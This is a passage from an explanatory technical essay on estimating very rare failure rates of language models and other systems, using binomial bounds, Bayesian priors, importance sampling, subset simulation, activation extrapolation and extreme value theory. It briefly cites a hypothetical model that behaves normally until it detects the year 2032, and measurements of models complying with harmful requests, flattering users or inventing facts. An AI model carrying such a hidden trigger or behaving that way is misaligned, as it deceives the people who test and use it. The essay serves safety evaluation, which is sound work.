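When a test does find failures, the exact binomial interval takes over. For k failures in n tests, the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. In symbols, the upper end U solves

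Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.025

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The middle columns of the table give results for a million tests, and the last column shows how many tests it takes to demonstrate a rate below one in a million if that many failures turn up along the way.

| Failures found | Estimated rate per million | 95% interval per million | Tests needed for a bound of 1 in a million |
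|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 million |

The first row has 3.7 rather than 3 because the interval leaves 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three and the last column put the whole 5% at the upper end. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless here because with no failures it has zero width, which implies that the system is perfect.

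Estimating a failure rate precisely takes far more data than putting a bound on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 10 million samples to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Those samples would contain about 100 failures.

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the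 cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles.

Waymo's cars have since driven about 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That is close to Kalra and Paddock's lowest requirement, which assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The same distance is much more informative about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that detecting a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes 161 million miles, and Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

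Language models are much cheaper to test than cars, so grading may become the bottleneck. With the grader from the earlier example, three million harmless outputs would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and someone would have to dismiss them all before the evaluator could report that no failures occurred. If the grader also misses 10% of real failures, the test needs about 3.3 million outputs to support the same bound. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described this shift in ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, writing that faster computers had made very long tests feasible and that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important.

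### Prompts that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes the tests are independent draws from the input distribution. Evaluators often break this assumption by writing a few prompts and having a language model produce variations.

Failures can depend on very small details. Kim and colleagues gave three models arithmetic word problems with interchangeable names and numbers. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b came when one of the fractions was 2/7. A test that draws its numbers at random from the full range still works, because the draws are still independent. But a tester who wrote one version with 1/4 and rephrased it a thousand times would miss most of the errors.

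Survey statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*. If n prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to three million clean tests made from 30,000 original prompts with 100 variants each.

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% bound on the failure rate |
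|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 275,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 0.5 | 59,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

You can't tell from a clean test which row applies, because there are no failures to correlate. The cautious choice is the last row, which counts each original prompt once. Corrections developed for ordinary benchmarks don't solve this problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction by Miller at Anthropic that widens the error bars on a benchmark score when questions are related. It relies on the spread of the results, and a test with no failures has no spread.

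Repeating the same prompts has a similar effect. Angell and colleagues collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million answers per model. If all those answers had been harmless, they would have put an upper bound of about one in a million on the average failure rate for those 313 requests. But even if the 313 were a random sample of harmful requests, the answers would have shown only that probably less than 1% of all such requests had a substantial failure rate.

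### Very high reliability

Aviation engineers reached the limits of testing decades ago because the rules for civil aircraft called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single test computer would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 computers running at once would take 114 years.

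They also found that testing would take only about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Flight software handles about ten inputs a second, and testers can't speed it up much. Chat assistants are closer to the first case because developers can run many copies at once. With 1,000 copies and ten seconds per conversation, three million tests take a little over eight hours. If each test is a task that takes an agent a full day, the same number of tests would take 1,000 copies about eight years.

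Finding and fixing failures does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes data from a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the total running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated average had grown less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A developer who retrains a model after a failure faces the same difficulty, because the earlier clean tests were run on a different model.

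### What prior evidence can add

Nobody judges a system by its test results alone. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine tests with earlier evidence, by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believed before testing, and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini began with an engineer who knows nothing in advance. After t₀ hours without a failure, this engineer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

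t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore 50%. The same formula works for queries. ChatGPT received roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. After three million tests without a failure, the chance that the next 2.5 billion messages will all be free of failures is about 0.1%.

A confident prior gives a more favorable estimate of reliability, but mostly because of the confidence already in it. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their two worked examples, the engineer had to start out believing that the chance was already 46% or 50%, so the test contributed almost nothing.

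The developer's record is one possible source of confidence. If n earlier products all met the target and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next product still has a one in ten chance of missing the target. This calculation assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The assumption looks even weaker for a new AI model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

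A December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation for leaving out prior evidence. The writer argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much test driving adds to the confidence that those precautions already justify. But when the writer's own group reworked the problem this way, it found that strong claims were still hard to prove and depended heavily on the starting confidence.

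Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this approach to language models. They define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure, given a stated mix of tasks. Their method groups tasks into domains such as coding and law, and uses results on one task to inform estimates for related tasks, such as programming in another language. They use a set of priors instead of a single one, and report the range of conclusions that results.

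A simplified example shows why the range is useful. One evaluator starts with no opinion, while another starts as confident as if they had already seen a million clean tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the first expects a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 and the second about 1 in a million. Readers can tell from this hundredfold gap that the conclusion comes mainly from the prior. After 10 million clean tests, the two expect about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 11 million, and the choice of prior hardly matters.

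Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrated the method on benchmark datasets. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks. They say it does not suit long conversations or agents, where one mistake can lead to the next. Severe failures are a particular concern in those settings.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate for software depends on the system and the evidence available. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, although later writers often cited them for one. British nuclear guidelines, however, did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant adding separate safety mechanisms.

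An AI developer can do the same by putting a filter between the assistant and the user. If the assistant gives a severe answer once in 10,000 queries, the filter misses one severe answer in 10,000, and the two fail independently, then one query in 100 million leads to harm. But if the odd wordings that mislead the assistant also mislead the filter, so that it misses half of those answers, the rate is 1 in 20,000. Each part needs only about 30,000 tests without a failure to support its own figure, but measuring directly how often they fail together takes as many tests as measuring the whole system.

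## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

A developer who relies on testing alone needs about 300 million tests without a failure to show that fewer than one query in 100 million leads to harm. Physicists and engineers can estimate such small probabilities from far fewer samples. They sample from an altered system that fails often and correct for the alteration, approach the failure in stages, or extrapolate from what they can measure. Researchers have tried all three methods on language models, mostly small ones.

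### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* takes its samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then gives each sample a weight that undoes the alteration. The weight is the sample's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. If p is the original distribution, q is the altered one, and h(x) is 1 when answer x is a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

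estimated failure probability = [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)] / k

Suppose an assistant can give three answers to a query, two of them harmful. An altered version gives the same answers with different probabilities.

| Answer | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.99989 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.00025 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

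The true failure probability is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011. An evaluator who draws 1,000 answers from the altered version can expect about 400 of answer A and 100 of answer B. Refusals count as zero, so the estimate is (400 × 0.00025 + 100 × 0.0001) / 1,000 = 0.00011. Its standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 8 million answers for the same precision.

The method works only if the altered version can produce every failure that the original can. Suppose the original also gives a harmful answer C once in 1,000 tries, and the altered version never does. The true failure probability is now 0.00111, but the estimate still settles at 0.00011, about a tenth of the true value, and drawing more samples makes the evaluator more confident in that wrong figure.

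An altered version that can produce a failure but hardly ever does is nearly as bad. If it gives answer C once in 100,000 tries, each C has a weight of 100. About 99% of 1,000-answer tests contain no C and give an estimate of roughly 0.00011. Nearly all the others contain one C and give an estimate of about 0.1, which is about 90 times the true value. No single test comes close to the true value, even though the average over many tests is exactly right, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate.

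An evaluator can easily spot a test that contains a C, because one answer supplies almost the whole total. A common check is another kind of effective sample size, calculated from the weights w of the failures in the sample:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For the 500 harmful answers in the first example, this is about 465. Adding a single C lowers it to 1. But the check can't detect the more common error of never drawing C, because the result is then still a reassuring 465.

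Defensive mixing is a precaution that draws some of the samples from the original version. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can exceed 10. But 100 original answers have only about a 10% chance of including a C, so defensive mixing is better at limiting large overestimates than at finding missing failures.

### Harmful answers to a fixed request

An evaluator with full access to a language model can calculate these weights exactly. The model's probability of producing an answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The same calculation gives the altered model's probability for that answer.

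Angell and colleagues used this method on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each of five open models, they made an altered version that gives harmful answers more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the weights more uneven. They therefore mixed the two versions' probabilities at each token and let the sampler switch to the original version partway through an answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

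With 1,000 altered samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers put the overall reduction in sampling at 10 to 20 times, and found that 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They also used 20 leading questions per behaviour to measure how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

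The evidence is weaker for very small probabilities. The researchers excluded every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, which was about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. That many samples can't confirm an estimate far below 1 in 10,000, yet the method estimated 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. For Qwen2.5-7B, it estimated exactly zero on the same request but 0.14 on a paraphrase. A zero estimate means only that the altered samples contained no failure with a measurable weight.

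A separate check used only the original models. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the paraphrase with the highest estimated probability and sampled 100 answers to it. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these paraphrases, compared with 11% of the original wordings. If the grader was right, the high estimates pointed to real weaknesses.

Estimates become less reliable as answers get longer, because the weight is a product of one factor per token and small mismatches accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A thousand answers of 100 tokens then give about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones, while a thousand answers of 1,000 tokens give less than a single one would. This is a problem for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Angell and colleagues give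 formulas for reasoning models and for whole conversations, but they tested them only on single replies from models that do not reason first.

### Learning where the failures are

The ideal altered distribution would contain only failures, in the same relative proportions as in the original. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single sample would be enough to find it. Building this distribution requires already knowing that probability, but the *cross-entropy method* approximates the distribution by learning from failures as it samples them. The method is named after the measure of mismatch between distributions that it minimises.

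Angell and colleagues used the method to choose their settings, while Kim and colleagues used it to choose the questions themselves. In the original distribution, every way of filling the blanks in their arithmetic problems was equally likely. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of problems and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. For each blank, calculate the share of failures that had each possible value, using importance weights to undo any earlier changes to the sampling.
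3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. After ten rounds, mix in some problems from the original distribution and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

Suppose one blank has ten possible fractions, and 80% of the failures involve 2/7. The probability of drawing 2/7 starts at 10%, rises to 17% after one round, and reaches about 56% after ten rounds.

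Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times, up to 24, and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. On one template, they could estimate the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling needs for the same precision. No other combination of model and template gave a reduction of more than about 17 times, and many gave less than five. The 156-fold reduction depended on a vote among 16 answers, and it practically disappeared with a vote among four. Voting removes one-off mistakes and leaves those the model makes consistently, which are easier to target. On a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more spread out, the method needed almost as many inferences as uniform sampling.

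The estimates separated models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2.4-fold difference between best and worst.

Kim and colleagues could check their 99% confidence intervals against the true rate because they had already run the models on all of the roughly 100,000 versions of each template. They repeated each estimate 100 times and reported only the settings for which at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the true rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't make this check, and could trust an interval that is too narrow.

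The method also needs some failures to start from. If a batch contains none, the sampling probabilities don't change. With a failure rate of one in a million and batches of a few thousand problems, this would probably happen in all ten rounds.

### Reaching a failure in stages

*Subset simulation* can start without any severe failures because it expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers exceed 500 tokens, a tenth of those exceed 2,000, and a tenth of those exceed 20,000. The probability of an answer longer than 20,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate each factor roughly. Nine such stages reach a probability of one in a billion. If each stage uses 1,000 samples, and every stage after the first reuses 100 from the stage before, the nine stages take 8,200 evaluations.

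The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe outcomes, which sets the first severity threshold. It then makes small random changes to the prompts it kept, accepting a change only if the outcome stays above the threshold. The rules for proposing changes preserve the prompts' relative probabilities under the original distribution. Once there are 1,000 samples again, the procedure raises the threshold to the level that 10% of them reach, and repeats.

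Eshra and colleagues applied this to runaway answers, defined as answers of at least 20,000 tokens. They treated the models as black boxes, sending prompts and reading the replies. To get a distribution they could sample and alter, they drew 200 random numbers for each prompt and converted them into 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary. The resulting prompts need not make sense.

In their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies reached at least 878 tokens. Among replies past that length, the longest tenth reached at least 1,719 tokens, and among replies past 1,719, the longest tenth reached at least 8,118. Of the replies past 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached the 20,000-token limit. The estimated probability of reaching the limit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling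 with the same number of prompts would be expected to produce about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 evaluations. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen nothing.

The paper's lowest count, 200 evaluations, comes from cases where at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour. Those estimates come from ordinary direct sampling. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, for example, exceeded the limit on all 200 prompts.

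The artificial prompts have a large effect on the results. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B had a 54.5% chance of a runaway answer when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, but a 0.93% chance when they came from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which would be very unusual for real traffic. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating how often users will meet the behaviour.

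Errors in subset simulation multiply, so nine factors that are each 20% too high give an estimate about five times too high. The samples in later stages also all descend from a few early survivors, so a type of failure that none of those survivors resembles may never appear. Repeating the whole procedure from a fresh start can expose this problem when the estimates disagree. Eshra and colleagues did this five times in each of four cases, and the average estimates fell within the error bars of direct sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities.

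The severity score also has to rise gradually on the way to a failure, as length does. A five-level grader that gives every refusal a zero could give 99.9% of answers a zero, leaving no top tenth to select.

### Random walks through whole answers

The random changes in subset simulation produce a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each sample depends only on the one before. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used such chains to explore a model's answers to a single prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. Their model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories and is thousands of times smaller than a modern chat assistant. The unwanted behaviour was text too difficult for children, and they measured difficulty with a standard readability formula.

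At each step, the program cuts the current story at a random point and the model writes a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, with a bias towards high difficulty scores. If s(x) is the score of story x and b is the strength of the bias, the chain eventually produces stories with probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(b × s(x))

Because p(x) appears in both the original and the biased distribution, it cancels when the researchers calculate the weights. They need only the stories and an estimate of one constant for each strength. They ran chains at ten strengths in each direction and combined the results with 200,000 ordinary samples.

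Using roughly 400 million tokens, about as many as 4.2 million ordinary stories would take, the chains reached densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Many of the hardest texts they found repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model still assigned them fairly high probability.

A chain can stay in one region for a long time and miss others. To guard against this, Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each run, when the chain still depends on its starting point, and dropped any bias strength at which separate chains disagreed too much. They also compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from their first halves. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust those only to the right order of magnitude.

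### Extrapolating without a failure

All these methods eventually have to produce a failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the test prompts never suggest that date, the model never misbehaves, and its ordinary answers contain no milder version of the failure for the methods to build on.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with an alternative they call *activation extrapolation*. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, and the last set determines the next token. Wu and Hilton recorded this last set for each of a sample of ordinary inputs, split each set into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. A thousand inputs then give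 a million artificial combinations, and the estimated probability is the share of combinations that would produce the unwanted token.

The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If each part reaches an extreme value on one input in a thousand, independence implies that both do so on one input in a million. But if the extremes always coincide, the true rate is one in a thousand.

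The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released the study, describes a deliberately simple test. The models had one, two or four layers, and a failure meant choosing one particular next token. The inputs were eight types of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, with every token drawn independently. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would almost always have returned zero. Importance sampling performed best, followed by the pairing method. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, did barely better than guessing the same number every time.

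In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the main methods and found that the ranking depends on how one scores the errors. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the original scoring formula gives a zero an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by first adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not normally have. Parulekar and Liu used a score that stays finite at zero, and added a method related to subset simulation that randomly changes activations instead of text. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the pairing method did better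 than theirs because it tends to overestimate. That bias might suit someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, but not someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms.

Although extrapolation came second, ARC is pursuing it because some failures may be practically impossible to find. ARC gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but calculating that code's probability is easy if the output is treated as random. The experiments so far are too simple to show whether extrapolation could also detect the model that waits for 2032.

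In the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate a model's rate of rare failures by extrapolating from less safe models. They blend the model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. In their data, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly along a straight line as the blend approaches the original. For example, if blends that were 40%, 60% and 80% original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the line would predict a rate of 0.01% for the original.

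This is preliminary work on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. The 30-fold saving applies to separating requests that the model obeys at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never obeys, and does not measure how accurate the predicted probabilities are. The method beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew directly from the less safe version, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues found useful. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern. If it bends between the last measured blend and the original model, the prediction could be badly wrong, and the measured points would not reveal the error.

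### Finding a failure and knowing its probability

*Red teaming* means attacking a model to find its failures. A successful attack, like any worst observed case, does not show how often the model fails. In the first example, half of the altered assistant's answers were harmful, while the original's failure rate was about 1 in 9,000. Without the weights, the evaluator would have had 500 harmful answers but would not have known the original's failure rate.

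Activation extrapolation may give a probability without producing any prompts that a developer could examine. The sampling methods supply both a probability and prompts, and Kim and colleagues suggest using the problems their method finds as training data or test cases.

The six studies differ in what their probabilities refer to and in how far anyone has checked them.

| Study | Source of randomness | Failure | Direct check |
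|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random tokens as input | One particular next token | About 4.3 billion runs for each input type |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one request | Harmful answer | 10,000 answers per request |
| Kim and colleagues | Random versions of a maths problem | Wrong majority answer | All of roughly 100,000 versions |
| Dorman and colleagues | Endings to one story opening | Difficult or improbable text | 4.2 million endings |
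| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts of 40 tokens | Runaway or repetitive answer | Direct sampling in 4 of 42 cases |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers to one request | Compliance with the request | 100,000 answers per request |

Only Wu and Hilton had enough data to check estimates well below one in a million. Even their reference figures are rough for the lowest probabilities, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

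These probabilities do not measure how often a model fails in public use. To reweight a prompt, an evaluator needs to know how likely it was under the original input distribution. The researchers who varied the inputs chose distributions for which they could calculate this or sample by a known rule, but no formula gives the probability of what users type. ARC suggests that a text-generating model could stand in for users, but the accuracy of the estimate would then depend on how closely the model imitates them.

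An evaluator could also draw 1,000 real queries at random, use importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probability of each, and average the results. This would measure the probability of very rare answers to ordinary queries with a reasonable amount of compute. But like any test of 1,000 queries, it would almost certainly miss a failure confined to one query in a million.

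## Extrapolating past the worst observed failure with extreme value theory

Flood engineers often have a century of records and must design for a flood expected once in a thousand years. They fit a curve to the most extreme values on record and extend it beyond the worst one. Extreme value theory supplies the family of curves to fit. An evaluator with 10,000 scored outputs could use the same method to estimate the severity that one output in a million exceeds. The method has long been used for rainfall and financial losses, but the few attempts to use it on language models have mostly shown that it easily goes wrong.

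### Two limit theorems

The average of many independent draws follows a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution that the draws come from. A similar theorem holds for maxima. Suppose an evaluator splits a long series of outputs into blocks of 1,000 and records the highest severity in each block. If the distribution of these block maxima, suitably rescaled, settles down to a limit as the blocks grow, that limit is always a *generalized extreme value distribution*:

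P(block maximum ≤ z) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the curve, s sets its spread, and the *tail index* ξ sets its shape. Fisher and Tippett identified the three possible shapes in 1928, according to *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023).

Keeping only one value per block wastes data, because the second-worst output in a bad block may be worse than the worst in a good one. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 proved a theorem that uses every value above a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the excesses over the threshold approach a *generalized Pareto distribution* as the threshold rises:

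P(S − u > y, given that S > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

S is the severity, y is the excess, and σ is a scale in the same units as S. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The tail index is the same in both theorems.

### Three types of tail

If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. For example, with σ = 1 and ξ = −0.2, no value can be more than 5 above the threshold.

If ξ is 0, the tail is exponential, so each further σ of severity divides the remaining probability by about 2.7. Jones and colleagues assumed an exponential tail when they extrapolated from a small set of queries to a much larger one.

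If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier than any exponential and eventually follows a power law. With ξ = 0.2, doubling an already large excess divides the probability of exceeding it by about 32. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean and the tail average are both infinite.

To find the level that outputs exceed with a small probability p, the evaluator needs σ, ξ and the share ζ of outputs above the threshold:

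level = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/p)^ξ − 1]

For ξ = 0, the formula is u + σ × ln(ζ/p). Hydrologists call the result a *return level*. Suppose 1% of outputs lie above the threshold, σ is 1 and ξ is 0.2. For the one-in-a-million level, ζ/p is 10,000. Since 10,000^0.2 is 6.31, the level lies (6.31 − 1)/0.2 = 26.5 above the threshold.

| Outputs exceed the level once in | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
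| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 million | 4.2 | 9.2 | 26.5 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 16.1 | 120.6 |

A test of 10,000 outputs provides data only for the top two rows, where the three tails are fairly similar. At a probability of one in a million, the heaviest tail reaches about six times as far as the bounded one, and at one in a billion, it reaches about 25 times as far.

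If ξ is below 1, the fitted curve also gives the tail average beyond any level. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this to train agents to avoid extreme losses.

### From a sample to a return level

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold high enough for the theorem to hold approximately and low enough to leave plenty of data above it.
2. Find the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable.
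3. Compare the fitted curve with the excesses, for instance with the Anderson–Darling test, which is especially sensitive to mismatches in the tails.
4. Repeat the fit at nearby thresholds. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The estimates of ξ should therefore stay level, apart from noise.
5. Calculate the return level and an interval around it.

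The interval should normally extend further above the estimate than below it, because a slightly heavier tail raises the level by more than a slightly lighter one lowers it. A *profile likelihood* interval allows for this. It contains every candidate level for which some σ and ξ fit the data nearly as well as the best estimates do.

The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. If 1% of 10,000 outputs lie above the threshold, n is 100. An estimate of ξ = 0 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.2, which is the full range of the table. With the scale σ fixed, the one-in-a-million level could lie anywhere from 4.2 to 26.5 above the threshold. In practice the range is somewhat narrower, because the estimate of σ tends to be too low when the estimate of ξ is too high.

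The choice of threshold adds uncertainty that the interval usually leaves out. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing it and tried most of them on 139 summers of daily rainfall in Padua. The methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution gave estimates of the 100-year level between 108 and 125 mm, even though their thresholds ranged from 14 to 53 mm. Most of the other methods used Hill's estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest values to the threshold. Their estimates ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is plainly wrong, since at least 41 days in the record had more than 48 mm of rain.

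Belzile and Davison found no threshold-selection method that was best for every distribution. They point out that most data have no correct threshold, because ordinary values merge gradually into extreme ones. Very high thresholds can give worse estimates because they leave too few values to fit. In their simulations, the threshold that best estimated the 99.9th percentile usually lay between the 87th and 90th percentiles.

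Scores from five-level graders also work poorly here, because all the excesses fall on one or two values, which is too few to fit a curve.

### Does the tail index distinguish language models?

Zhou tested whether ξ reveals differences between models that the mean and the tail average miss. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each continued 30,000 sentence openings from a public dataset. A classifier called Detoxify then gave each continuation a toxicity probability between 0 and 1. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five checks for any pair of models:

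- The means are equivalent, with the whole 95% interval for their difference inside a set tolerance.
- The averages over the worst tenth are equivalent in the same sense.
- Each model has at least 500 outputs above the threshold.
- The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the fit for either model.
- Each model's ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

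A pair that passed all five counted as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the two estimates were more than 0.10 apart.

The number of excesses that each model needs follows from the standard error of ξ:

n ≥ 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

Δξ is the difference to be detected. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. When ξ is near 0, the formula reduces to about 15.7/(Δξ)².

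| Difference in ξ | Excesses per model | Prompts, threshold at 95th percentile | Prompts, threshold at 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

Zhou's pilot for this study tested Qwen on 2,000 prompts, with and without input noise, which left only 100 excesses in each condition. The noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the Anderson–Darling test did not reject either fit. But the standard error of that 0.28 difference is about 0.26, so chance could easily produce it. With 30,000 prompts, the difference fell to 0.009.

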